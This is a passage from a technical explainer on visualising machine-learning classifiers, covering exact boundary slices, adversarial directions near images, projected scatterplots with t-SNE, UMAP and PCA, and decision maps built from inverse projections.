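| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 66.5% |

Retraining a ResNet-18 thus changes the label of about one position in six on these planes, although the old and new networks agree on 96% of test images. Each picture is exact for the network that produced it, but some of its detail depends on the random initialisation and would change with retraining. The agreement scores do not correct for chance, and two networks that picked among three labels at random would agree on a third of positions. The vision transformer reached only 75% test accuracy, against 95% for the ResNet-18, so the comparison between designs is also partly between a well-trained network and a poorly trained one.

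Slices have also helped to explain how test error changes with network size. When some training labels are wrong, test error first falls as a network gets wider, then rises, and then falls again. The peak is near the width at which the network is just large enough to fit its training data. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths with 20% of the labels wrong. Near that width, the slices broke up into many small patches, which changed from one training run to the next. Narrower and wider networks had smoother zones. A count of separate patches over 1,000 planes peaked at about the same width. The count also had a small peak when all the labels were right, although no peak was visible in the test error. Averaging over many planes makes a result depend much less on the choice of any one plane.

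### Exact boundaries on a plane

A grid can miss thin zones on a tilted slice, just as it can on a chart of two features. For some networks, *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the boundary on the slice without a grid. It uses the fact that a network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so the network follows a single linear formula within any region where no unit switches on or off.

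For example, a small network might have two units that output max(0, u) and max(0, v), where u and v are the coordinates on the plane. It labels a point "yes" when the two outputs sum to more than 1.

1. The units switch along the lines u = 0 and v = 0, which divide the plane into four quadrants.
2. In the upper right quadrant both units are on, the sum is u + v, and the boundary is the line u + v = 1.
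3. In the lower right quadrant only the first unit is on, and the boundary is u = 1. In the upper left it is v = 1.
4. In the lower left quadrant the sum is 0 everywhere, so there is no boundary.

The complete boundary rises vertically to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1) and continues horizontally to the left. The two corners are exact, whereas a grid would locate them only to within its spacing.

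For a deeper network, SplineCam repeats the process layer by layer. The first layer's switching lines cut the window into polygons. Inside each polygon the first layer is linear, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines, which cut the polygon into smaller ones. After the last layer, the program finds the straight piece of boundary in each polygon, if there is one. The only error is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic.

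The running time depends on the number of polygons. For a network with one layer of 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, the program found 132,569 polygons in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find a thousand. The method works only for piecewise linear networks, not those with smooth units. Humayun and colleagues also replaced the VGG networks' max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch of the image, with simpler operations, so their VGG results are exact only for the altered networks.

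Every position on a slice is a complete input, so one can also look at the inputs on the boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Some images on its boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the region it classifies as 2 extends too far. A projection doesn't allow this check, because each position on its chart corresponds to many inputs.

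Another of their examples follows a classifier of two cat breeds through training, on planes through three cat photographs. On one plane, the boundary moved out of the plotted area between the 100th and 150th pass through the training data. The later charts showed only one label, so a reader who saw only those would not know where the boundary had gone.

### Planes aimed at the nearest boundary

A plane through photographs shows the directions from one image towards others, but most directions in the input space lead elsewhere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stress how many directions lead away from the data. If the data vary in k independent directions, the other n − k do, which is 783 out of 784 for the photographs of the turning teapot. A classifier can label every real photograph correctly and still be wrong about inputs right next to them. These inputs, called adversarial examples, are images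 with changes too small for people to notice that still get a different label.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the space around individual images in the directions where the boundary is closest. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten for each label, all of which their main networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched numerically for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 perpendicular directions. The search finds good approximations but does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

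The search found 50 directions that reach the boundary for each of the 100 images, so the boundary must bend around each image or consist of several surfaces. If it were one flat surface near an image, the first direction would be perpendicular to it, and every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it.

The decision boundary of an ordinarily trained network is also very close to the images. Moving the images by 0.25 in the nearest direction cut the network's accuracy from 95% to 2%, and moving them the same distance in the tenth direction cut it to 10%. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 brightness values of an image, changes each value by about one step on a scale of 0 to 255. A second network had adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. Moving the images by the same distance cut its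 accuracy from 91% to 80% in the nearest direction and did not reduce it in the tenth.

To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of them for each image. They started with mixtures of the first few directions and then used larger sets, up to all 50. The average distance grew smoothly but more slowly than the number of directions, and most of the growth came from the first few. They read this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets or the result of sharp spikes in the boundary. In their view, images sit beside a large, continuous region of inputs with other labels.

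The evidence has gaps. The researchers counted only boundary points whose brightness values were all in the permitted range, which left as few as 40% of the sampled mixtures for the ordinary network and as few as 60% for the adversarially trained one. Mixtures with a distant boundary are more likely to be excluded, so the average distances are probably too low. One hundred samples could also miss a narrow spike in a space of 50 dimensions. The pattern was harder to establish on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

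Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves, for 50 of the images and ten directions each. At every boundary point they examined, it curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, like a saddle. It curved more strongly between an image and its altered version than between two ordinary test images, and adversarial training made it flatter in both places. The training method affected the curvature much more than the network's design did. Measuring curvature requires a smooth boundary, so they trained networks with smooth units, which SplineCam cannot handle. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces and bends only at the creases between them, where their formula does not apply.

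Their pictures are true cross-sections centred on an image. One axis is a direction from the search, and the other is chosen so that the plane contains the farthest boundary point they sampled. In most pictures the boundary recedes smoothly between the two, but in a minority it extends much further out.

### How much the choice of plane matters

The same ResNet can look safe on one slice and fragile on another, even though both show its decisions exactly. On a plane through three photographs, an image typically sits well inside a region with its own label, and the boundary lies some distance away towards the other images. On a plane along Paiton and colleagues' directions, the boundary passes very close to the image. The first slice is useful for seeing how the classifier treats inputs between known examples, and the second for seeing how small a change can alter the label. Without knowing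 how the plane was chosen, a reader cannot tell which of these a slice shows.

Humayun and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice matters less than this. They drew 20 slices at random angles around each of five photographs and measured the average size of the polygons on each slice. The averages varied between angles less than a tenth as much as individual polygons varied within a slice, and the researchers suggest that a single slice might be enough to characterise a network near an image. But an average over many polygons always varies less than the polygons themselves, so the comparison is a weak test. Polygon size also does not determine where the boundary is. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself and found that it curved much more in the directions from their search than in random ones. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks also differed less in random directions,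 so someone comparing them on random slices could easily underestimate the effect of adversarial training.

Software can search for good planes, so that they need not be chosen at random or by the user. *Hole or grain?* (2020) proposes a numerical index for this search and gives examples of four-feature datasets with hollow regions that are obvious on one slice through the centre and invisible on another. An index finds only the kind of structure it measures, so the analyst still has to decide in advance which kind to look for.

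A flat plane cannot follow data that curve through the input space. A plane through three photographs of the turning teapot usually contains none of the others, and nearly all of the slice is blurred blends of those three. Decision maps replace the plane with a curved surface that can stay close to the data, but distances on the map no longer match distances in the input space.

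## Scatterplots of projected data, coloured by the classifier's labels

A projected scatterplot shows each data point as a dot, coloured by the label the classifier gives the point from its full list of features. The classifier runs once per point, however many features there are. The colours match the classifier's labels exactly, so what a reader can learn depends mostly on how the projection positions the dots.

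### How three common methods place the points

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear projection, like those compared with slices above, but its two directions are computed from the data. They are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and they span the plane with the smallest total squared distance to the data points.

PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two dots that are far apart on the chart are also far apart in the input space, but two dots that are close together may not be. The chart also depends on the units of the features, so analysts usually rescale them first. If the lender recorded income in single units instead of thousands, the variance of income would be a million times larger and the first axis would show almost nothing else. PCA ignores the labels, so a feature that varies little can disappear from the chart even if it determines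 every label.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which dates from 2008, aims to keep neighbours together. It first turns the distances from each point i into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two inputs, and the sum runs over all points k other than i. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by the number of points gives a single value pᵢⱼ for each pair. On the chart, where the dots have positions yᵢ, t-SNE uses a curve with a longer tail:

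qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

It then moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch, measured by the sum Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). A pair that is close in the data but far apart on the chart adds a large term. A pair that is far apart in the data adds almost nothing wherever its dots lie, although placing them close together leaves less q for other pairs, because the q values must sum to 1.

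With σᵢ = 1, a point at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61 before the division, a point at distance 5 has 0.000004, and a point at distance 10 has about 10⁻²². The last two are both practically zero, so they do little to make t-SNE place one cluster twice as far away as another. The method also sets σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, its σᵢ values are ten times as large, and the two clusters appear about the same size in the plot.

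UMAP, introduced in 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight w between 0 and 1. It computes a similar weight v from the positions on the chart and minimises

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

The w term pulls linked points together and the (1 − w) term pushes unlinked points apart. Like t-SNE, UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, and the distances between clusters and the density within them are unreliable.

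PCA has a formula that can place any new input, but t-SNE produces positions only for the points it received. The sum that t-SNE minimises can also have several local minima, so different runs can produce different layouts.

### False neighbours and missing neighbours

A projection can put two dots together although the inputs are far apart (a false neighbour), or separate two inputs that are close (a missing neighbour). Two standard scores count these errors. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours:

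T(k) = 1 − 2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

N is the number of points and k is the size of the neighbourhood. For each point i, the inner sum covers the points j that are among i's k nearest on the chart but not in the data, and r(i, j) is j's rank when points are sorted by their distance from i in the data. Continuity uses the same formula for points that are among the k nearest in the data but not on the chart, with ranks taken from the chart. Both scores equal 1 when every point has the same k nearest neighbours on the chart and in the data.

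For example, suppose we have six photographs of the teapot on its turntable, at 0°, 60°, 110°, 190°, 255° and 330°, and that photographs taken at closer angles look more alike. We can keep the arithmetic short by laying them out on a line and using k = 1, which makes the factor before the sums 1/24.

One layout cuts the circle open and places each photograph along a line by its angle. The photographs at 0° and 330° are only 30° apart on the circle but land at opposite ends of the line. The nearest dot to the 0° photograph is now the 60° one, which is its second nearest on the circle, and the 330° photograph has a similar small error, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2/24 = 0.92. The photographs at 0° and 330° are each other's nearest neighbours on the circle but only fifth nearest on the line, so continuity is 1 − 8/24 = 0.67.

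Another layout flattens the circle by using the cosine of the angle. The photographs at 110° and 255°, which are 145° apart, lie almost on top of each other. Trustworthiness falls to 0.58, and continuity is 0.71. If a classifier gave these two photographs different labels, the flattened layout would show overlapping colours even though the classifier separates them easily. The cut layout, by contrast, can split a single zone into two distant groups.

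Both scores are averages over all points, so a good overall score can hide a badly distorted patch.

### What the colours suggest

Readers usually take overlapping colours as a sign that the classifier will struggle, and dots near a border between colours as uncertain cases. They are sometimes right. *Statistical Machine Learning for Medicinal Plant Leaves Classification* (2026) plots leaves on axes from linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the labels. Needle-shaped and heart-shaped leaves formed clean groups. Diamond, round and simple round leaves overlapped in every view, and the random forest under study made most of its errors among them.

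The chart's meaning also depends on which labels set the colours. Colouring the points by their true labels shows how mixed the classes are, while colouring them by predicted labels shows what the classifier does. With predicted labels, a classifier that labels every patient healthy produces a chart of a single colour. The leaf charts show both versions side by side, which makes the errors visible.

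A dot's distance from the border between colours on the chart is a poor guide to how far the input it represents is from the decision boundary. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, changing photographs by much less than the distances between them made an ordinarily trained network mislabel nearly all of them. A photograph's dot can therefore be in the middle of a cluster of its own colour even when the photograph is very close to the decision boundary.

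Overplotting can hide the colours. Drawing 70,000 handwritten digits as dots of 3 by 3 pixels without overlap would take 630,000 pixels, but a chart of 500 by 500 pixels has only 250,000. Where red and blue dots overlap, the reader sees the colour drawn last. Random drawing order, smaller dots and transparency reduce the problem.

The software never ran the classifier in the white space between clusters, so the chart contains no information about the classifier there. Readers can easily mistake this space for a gap between the classes, or for a region where the classifier is unsure. With t-SNE and UMAP, part of the white space comes from the method, which pushes non-neighbours apart. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between showing a high-dimensional dataset, as a scatterplot does, and showing the high-dimensional space.

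### Does visual separation predict accuracy?

Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017), in *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, tested whether a scatterplot can predict how well a classifier will do. They held out a third of each of four datasets for testing, drew t-SNE charts, and trained support vector machines, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each point the majority label of its closest training points. They measured how well the charts separated the classes with the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a dot's six nearest dots that have the same true label as the dot.

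| Dataset | Number of labels | Neighbourhood hit on test data | Best accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (synthetic), all 500 features | 2 | 51% | 66% |
| Madelon, 20 selected features | 2 | 74% | 89% |
| Skin lesions, all 369 features | 2 | 62% | 78% |
| Skin lesions, 20 selected features | 2 | 63% | 78% |
| Corel photographs, all 150 features | 10 | 83% | 92% |
| Corel, 10 features chosen to recognise dinosaurs | 10 | 22% | 35% |
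| Parasites and impurities, 260 features | 7 | 68% | 93% |
| Parasites only, 260 features | 6 | 82% | 95% |

Within each dataset, the hit and the accuracy mostly rose together. The charts also showed where errors would occur. Four types of Corel photograph overlapped in the training chart, and many of the test errors came from that area. The dinosaur features separated dinosaurs almost perfectly from the other nine types but mixed up those nine with each other, as the chart had suggested.

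The hit is harder to compare across datasets. The parasite images with impurities had a lower hit than Madelon with 20 features but a higher accuracy. Base rates also differ. Two random skin lesions share a label 54% of the time, so a hit of 62% is only slightly better than chance. Removing the impurities raised the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 82% to 89%, but that of the support vector machine only from 93% to 95%. The chart was a better guide to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses distances, as t-SNE does.

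Rauber and colleagues also built a case where the chart fails. They sampled points from two parallel ten-dimensional planes, one per label, with a gap much smaller than the usual distance between neighbours on the same plane. The t-SNE chart mixed the colours completely, yet a linear support vector machine got 100% on the test data. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 51% and the random forest 55%.

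Separation on the chart is therefore more informative than overlap. If a straight line separates the colours on a PCA chart, the same line defines a flat surface in the input space that separates those points. Overlap means only that the two plotted directions are not enough to separate them. The argument is looser for t-SNE, but if a method that never saw the labels puts the colours in separate groups, the distances between inputs must carry information about the labels.

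The 2017 results come from four datasets, and the researchers themselves judged the charts. They had tried other projections and chose t-SNE partly because it gave the best predictions, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

Benato, Falcão and Telea (2023), in *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling*, used projections to label training data from five sets of microscope images of intestinal parasites, in which only 1% of the images had labels. A network turned each image into 512 numbers, t-SNE reduced these to two, and an algorithm spread the few labels to neighbouring dots. They then trained a second network on the resulting labels. For parasite eggs without impurities, this method reached 96% accuracy with 17 labelled images, against 81% for a network trained on those 17 alone. For protozoan cysts with impurities,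 where the t-SNE charts were a jumble, the best version reached 74%, against 85% for the network trained on the labelled images alone.

They conclude that separation in the data, separation on the chart and accuracy go together. But the experiment's design produces part of that link, because the second network was trained on labels taken from the chart. Bad charts produced bad labels, and a classifier trained on bad labels will do badly even if the images are easy to tell apart.

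Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Classes are Not Clusters*, also question scores that compare the clusters on a chart with the labels. They point out that one class can form several separate groups in the original data and that several classes can merge into one group, so a faithful chart of such data would get a poor score. SVHN's light and dark digits, described earlier, are an example of one class forming separate groups.

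Researchers still judge models this way. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) examines vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on medical scans. It uses t-SNE charts and the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated classes and near 0 for overlapping ones. Chest X-rays scored 0.026, which the paper interprets as a weak signal from the part of the model that encodes images. The highest average, for brain scans, was only 0.10. The parallel planes would also score near zero, so training a simple classifier on the encoded images would be a more direct test. *Multimodal Optical Feature Extraction with a Free-Space Photonic Extreme Learning Machine* (2026) reports high accuracy on recordings of spoken digits despite weak overall separation between the classes.

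### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to chart the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that these charts distort the data too much for exploratory analysis. They fitted cells into the outline of an elephant and reported that this layout scored about as well on their measures as the usual charts.

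Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that those were the wrong measures. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but showed that both were far better than the elephant-shaped chart at keeping neighbours together and cell types apart. The two sides disagree less about the distortion than about whether reliable neighbourhoods are enough to make a chart useful. Irizarry (2024) takes a middle position in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calling UMAP a powerful tool for exploration that easily misleads people who do not know how it works.

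Earlier proofs had established that, under certain conditions, t-SNE's chart is clustered if the data are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, show that the chart can also contain clusters when the data have none, and can fail to show clusters that the data do have.

The formula for p(j|i) shows how a chart can exaggerate clusters. Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 10 between them, and then add 1,000 to all of them. One way to do this is to give every point its own extra feature, equal to √500 for that point and 0 for all others. Each exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction, so t-SNE computes the same probabilities and can draw the same chart. The chart still shows clearly separate groups, although points in the same group are now 31.64 apart and points in different groups 31.78, a difference of less than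 half a per cent.

People often check a projection by running the method again to see whether the clusters persist. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) warns that on some datasets the clusters and outliers change from run to run, but on others the layout is extremely stable even though it fits noise. It cites a UMAP chart, from a project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers, that drew criticism because its neat clusters, coloured by self-reported race, were an artefact of the method.

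Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on interactive data analysis to measure how common misuse of the two methods is. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Based on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how far apart classes are. Papers often used them for the unsuitable tasks, and 44% of the 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

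The review may overstate the harm, because it classifies a paper by its method and task, sometimes inferring the task from a case study, and does not check whether the paper's conclusions were wrong. By the same standard, about half the uses of PCA were also misuses.

The researchers also interviewed twelve people who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a chart with well-separated groups that was easy to interpret or looked good, and four had done so without understanding what the settings do. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything else. Adjusting settings by hand is a serious problem for charts of classifiers, because someone who does it until the colours separate can no longer treat the separation as evidence.

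Jeon and colleagues list judging a classifier from a coloured scatterplot as an unsuitable task, but they and the results from 2017 can both be right. They object that t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the distance between classes, although they accept that the methods show well how mixed the classes are, and the neighbourhood hit measures only mixing. A reader can use a t-SNE chart to find classes that blend into each other, but not to decide which of two well-separated pairs of classes the classifier will distinguish more easily.

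The problem may also be less widespread outside research on visualisation. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also reports that they often read these charts in ways that can lead to bias or spurious conclusions.

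### Mixing variance with class separation

PCA may hide the differences that matter to a classifier because it ignores the labels. Linear discriminant analysis uses the labels to find axes that maximise the spread between classes relative to the spread within them. With two labels, however, it yields only one axis, so variation in every other direction is lost.

Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, combine the two aims in a linear method called principal covariates classification. It starts from a trained classifier's scores. If X is the table of data and Z the table of scores, the method looks for a projection T = XP that minimises

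α · (error in rebuilding X from T) + (1 − α) · (error in rebuilding Z from T)

Both errors are sums of squares. The method is PCA at α = 1 and uses only the scores at α = 0. The solution comes from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix αXXᵀ + (1 − α)ZZᵀ, so it needs no step-by-step search.

For a yes/no classifier with a linear score, they suggest a small α such as 0.05. One direction on the chart then follows the score almost exactly, so the decision boundary is close to a straight line. The other direction shows variation in the data that hardly affects the label. With more labels this no longer works, because fully reconstructing the scores takes at least as many dimensions as there are labels.

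They tested the method on 769 X-ray spectra of sulfur compounds. For each chart, they trained a new logistic regression on the two coordinates and measured its accuracy on held-out compounds:

| Property to predict | PCA | Linear discriminant analysis | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of sulfur bond | 87% | 85% | 89% |
| Aromatic or not | 48% | 73% | 77% |

PCA does badly on aromaticity because the largest differences between the spectra come from other properties. For a third property, the sulfur's oxidation state, PCA separated the classes perfectly, so the mixed method could not improve the separation. On 5,767 molecules, of which 193 were toxic in one laboratory test, logistic regression on the PCA chart classified every molecule as non-toxic. The toxic molecules became easier to pick out as α fell.

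The accuracies are those of the new classifiers trained on the charts. They measure how well two coordinates separate the true labels, but not how closely the chart matches the original classifier.

On MNIST's ten handwritten digits, UMAP separated the classes much better than a linear projection did, without using any labels. Logistic regression on all the pixels reaches 92% accuracy, so flat boundaries can separate most of the digits in the full space, but no single plane shows all of those boundaries. Jorgensen and colleagues got clearer UMAP charts by first reducing the data to fewer dimensions with their own method instead of PCA.

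### When the projection knows the labels

A projection chosen using the labels can separate the classes even when the features are unrelated to the labels. Suppose 50 patients each have 1,000 random measurements, and we label each patient by tossing a coin. We look for a direction a such that x·a, where x is a patient's measurements, equals 1 for every patient labelled heads and 0 for every patient labelled tails. This gives 50 equations with 1,000 unknowns, so a solution almost certainly exists. A chart with this axis separates the two groups perfectly, but a fifty-first patient's position on it would be unrelated to their coin toss.

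Similarly, for the skin lesions in the 2017 study, the researchers used the training labels to select the 20 best of 369 features, then drew the charts with t-SNE, which does not use labels. The neighbourhood hit rose from 65% to 72% on the training data but stayed at about 62% on the test data. With Madelon, where 20 of the features were informative, the same procedure raised it from 54% to 84% on the training data and from 51% to 74% on the test data. In both cases, the training chart alone overstated how well the classes separated.

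The best protection is to fix the projection using the training data and then plot held-out points with it. The leaf charts and those by Jorgensen and colleagues include test points for this reason. Jorgensen and colleagues found that linear discriminant analysis packed the training points of each class too tightly and then did worse on new compounds. They limit the effect by regularising the classifier and keeping some of the variance. Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. If the colours separate just as well in the shuffled chart, the original separation is meaningless.

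Knowing the labels can still help when the chart is meant to show the classifier. Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer argue in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers* that the task is not well defined without them, because neither the data nor the boundary fits into two dimensions. They therefore measure the distance between two inputs by how much the label probabilities change on the path between them, an idea that DeepView later adopted. The labels can be the true ones or the classifier's own. If they are the classifier's own, the chart can help a reader see how the classifier divides the data, but not whether the division is right, because even a very inaccurate classifier can produce well-separated groups.

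## Decision maps: colouring every pixel by the classifier's answer

A projected scatterplot leaves most of the chart blank. A decision map fills in the blank space by making up a complete input for every pixel, running the classifier on it and colouring the pixel by the answer. How the software makes up those inputs strongly affects the picture.

### The procedure, with one pixel worked through

Wang breaks the procedure into seven steps:

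1. Train the classifier f, or take an existing one.
2. Choose a projection P and build an approximate inverse, P⁻¹, which turns positions back into inputs.
3. Project the data to get a scatterplot.
4. Lay a regular grid of pixels over the scatterplot.
5. Turn each pixel p into an input, P⁻¹(p).
6. Run the classifier on that input to get the label f(P⁻¹(p)).
7. Give the pixel the colour of that label.

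Steps 2 and 3 usually use the classifier's training data. They can also use test data or unlabelled data, which Wang expects to improve the map because the positions then cover more of the inputs that the classifier will receive.

As an example, take the lender's three-feature model, which computes z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 8 from years in the job, income in thousands and repaid loans. It predicts repayment when z is above 0. Suppose we want the colour of the pixel at position (4, 3), and the three nearest dots belong to these applicants:

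| Applicant | Position | Years | Income | Repaid loans | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | (6, 3) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| C | (4, 5) | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

A simple inverse projection takes a weighted average of the three applicants, where each weight is one over the applicant's squared distance from the pixel. The distances are 1, 2 and 2, so the weights are 1, ¼ and ¼, or ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙ after scaling to add up to 1. The pixel's input is then 3 years in the job, an income of 2.5 and 0.5 repaid loans. For this input z = 3 + 5 + 1.5 − 8 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the pixel gets the colour for "will repay".

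The nearest dot, A, has the other label. Halfway between A's dot and the pixel, the same calculation gives z = −0.98, so a decision boundary runs between them, about 0.71 of the way from the dot to the pixel. If we instead use one over the plain distance as the weight, the boundary moves to 0.26 of the way. The classifier and the dots are the same in both cases, so a boundary's position on the map depends on the inverse projection as well as on the classifier. The example also shows that the made-up inputs can be impossible, since no applicant has repaid half a loan.

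### Why a projection has no true inverse

A projection has an exact inverse only if each position on the chart belongs to exactly one input. Linear projections have no exact inverse here, because inputs that differ only in the hidden directions share a position. The usual inverse for PCA picks the input that lies on the plane of the two main directions, which passes through the average of the data. A decision map made with PCA and this inverse is therefore a slice along that plane.

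Espadoto and colleagues illustrate this with points spread over a hollow sphere. PCA flattens the sphere, so its front and back land on top of each other. A learned inverse made its largest errors in the middle of the chart, where the front and back are farthest apart. t-SNE and UMAP open up the surface, and the errors were mostly along the edges of the opened surface. The total error was much smaller for these two methods, because few points that are far apart on the sphere shared a position on the chart.

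t-SNE, which places only the points it receives, has no formula to invert in the first place. And no projection can match data one to one with positions on a plane, as Schulz and colleagues note, if the data vary in more than two independent directions.

Where different inputs overlap in a projection, the inverse can return only one input for each pixel. In a t-SNE chart of animal photographs, Wang found an area where cats and wild animals overlapped, although the full set of features separates them. An ordinary inverse projection turns a pixel there into a cat, a wild animal or a mixture, and the user cannot control which. *LCIP* (2026) presents an inverse that the user can steer. In practice, designers accept an inverse that approximately recovers each data point, so that P⁻¹(P(x)) ≈ x, and gives plausible inputs in between.

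### Interpolating between data points

iLAMP, which dates from 2012, works much like the lender example. For each position it takes nearby dots and combines their original inputs, with weights that depend on the distances on the chart. A 2015 successor uses radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on chosen positions that fade with distance. The inverse is a weighted sum of these bumps, and it changes more smoothly from pixel to pixel.

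Averaging works better for features such as income than for images, because the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Wang compared several inverse projections on pictures of clothing and found that both interpolation methods blended high heels with boots. Both methods were also sensitive to outliers. On a chart of handwritten digits, a single 2 lay between the 4s and the 6s, and both methods turned a pixel near it into a 2. A neural network trained on the same chart turned that pixel into a 6.

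A map drawn with interpolation tends to show a small zone around each stray point. Wang treats the zone around a stray 2 as an error because most of the digits nearby were 4s and 6s. But the 2 is a real input, and a map without its zone doesn't show how the classifier treats similar digits.

### Training a network to invert the projection

NNinv, the inverse projection in Espadoto and colleagues' work, is a neural network that takes the two coordinates of a position and outputs all n features. Each training example pairs the position yᵢ of a data point with its original features xᵢ. Training minimises the mean absolute error, the average of |xᵢ − P⁻¹(yᵢ)| over all features and data points. Because the network is a formula, it gives an output for any position, even one with no data nearby. It can learn to invert any projection, because it needs only the positions that the projection produced.

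The network has four hidden layers of ReLU units. Its last layer keeps each output between 0 and 1, the range to which the researchers scale the features. They tried 1,536 configurations and found that network size made little difference. On handwritten digits, the best network had layers of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 units and an average error of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.063 for a network with four layers of 480 units. As few as 500 training examples gave an acceptable error.

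The images that NNinv produces are blurrier than the originals, partly because the network is trained to minimise mean absolute error. When several inputs share a position, the network can return only one output there, and the median of each feature gives the smallest error. If three applicants with incomes of 2, 2 and 9 share a position, the best output is 2. The mean would be 4.3, and neither value is close to the third applicant's income. The map colours that position by the classifier's answer for this compromise, which may differ from its answer for the third applicant.

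The main advantage of NNinv is speed. For 40,000 positions or more, it was roughly ten times faster than radial basis functions and nearly a hundred times faster than iLAMP. It computes the input for a single position in less than 10 milliseconds in a web browser on a laptop, so a user can move the mouse over a map and watch the input change.

### DBM: any projection, then an inverse

Decision Boundary Maps (DBM) keep the projection and its inverse separate, so the user can choose any projection. *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* (Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea, 2018) presented the first version, which used iLAMP as the inverse. Later versions use NNinv.

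The 2018 work compared three classifiers on 2,310 samples from outdoor images, with 19 features and seven labels such as sky, grass and brick. Scatterplots coloured by each classifier's labels looked nearly the same, but the decision maps differed clearly. This was especially true for the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose zones stretched into areas that the other two labelled differently. It was also the most accurate, at 95%, against 89% for logistic regression and 87% for a support vector machine. All three maps used the same projected points, so the differences between them must come from the classifiers. Patterns that all three maps share may come from the projection.

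In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (2019), Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues tested 28 projections to find which worked best, drawing a map with each one for each of four classifiers. The data were pictures of T-shirts and ankle boots, which a flat boundary can separate, and all four classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers therefore expected two compact zones with a simple boundary, and kept the five projections that came closest. On a harder task with ten types of clothing, t-SNE and UMAP gave the most compact zones and simplest boundaries of the five.

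The test relies on judging the maps by eye, which favours tidy pictures. This makes sense for the T-shirts and boots, since a ragged map of an easy problem is probably wrong. But with ten types of clothing, nobody knows how simple the true boundaries are, and maps made with t-SNE and UMAP could look better just because these methods pull groups apart.

Many of the maps contained small islands of one colour inside a zone of another. The 2019 work lists three possible causes:

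- The projection put a point among others that it does not resemble, so the island does not exist in the input space.
- Similar inputs really do have different labels, and the classifier has learned this.
- The classifier is wrong about an input that resembles its neighbours.

Plotting the misclassified data points as white discs helps identify the third cause. An island without a disc could have either of the other two causes, and the map alone does not show which.

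### Several samples per pixel

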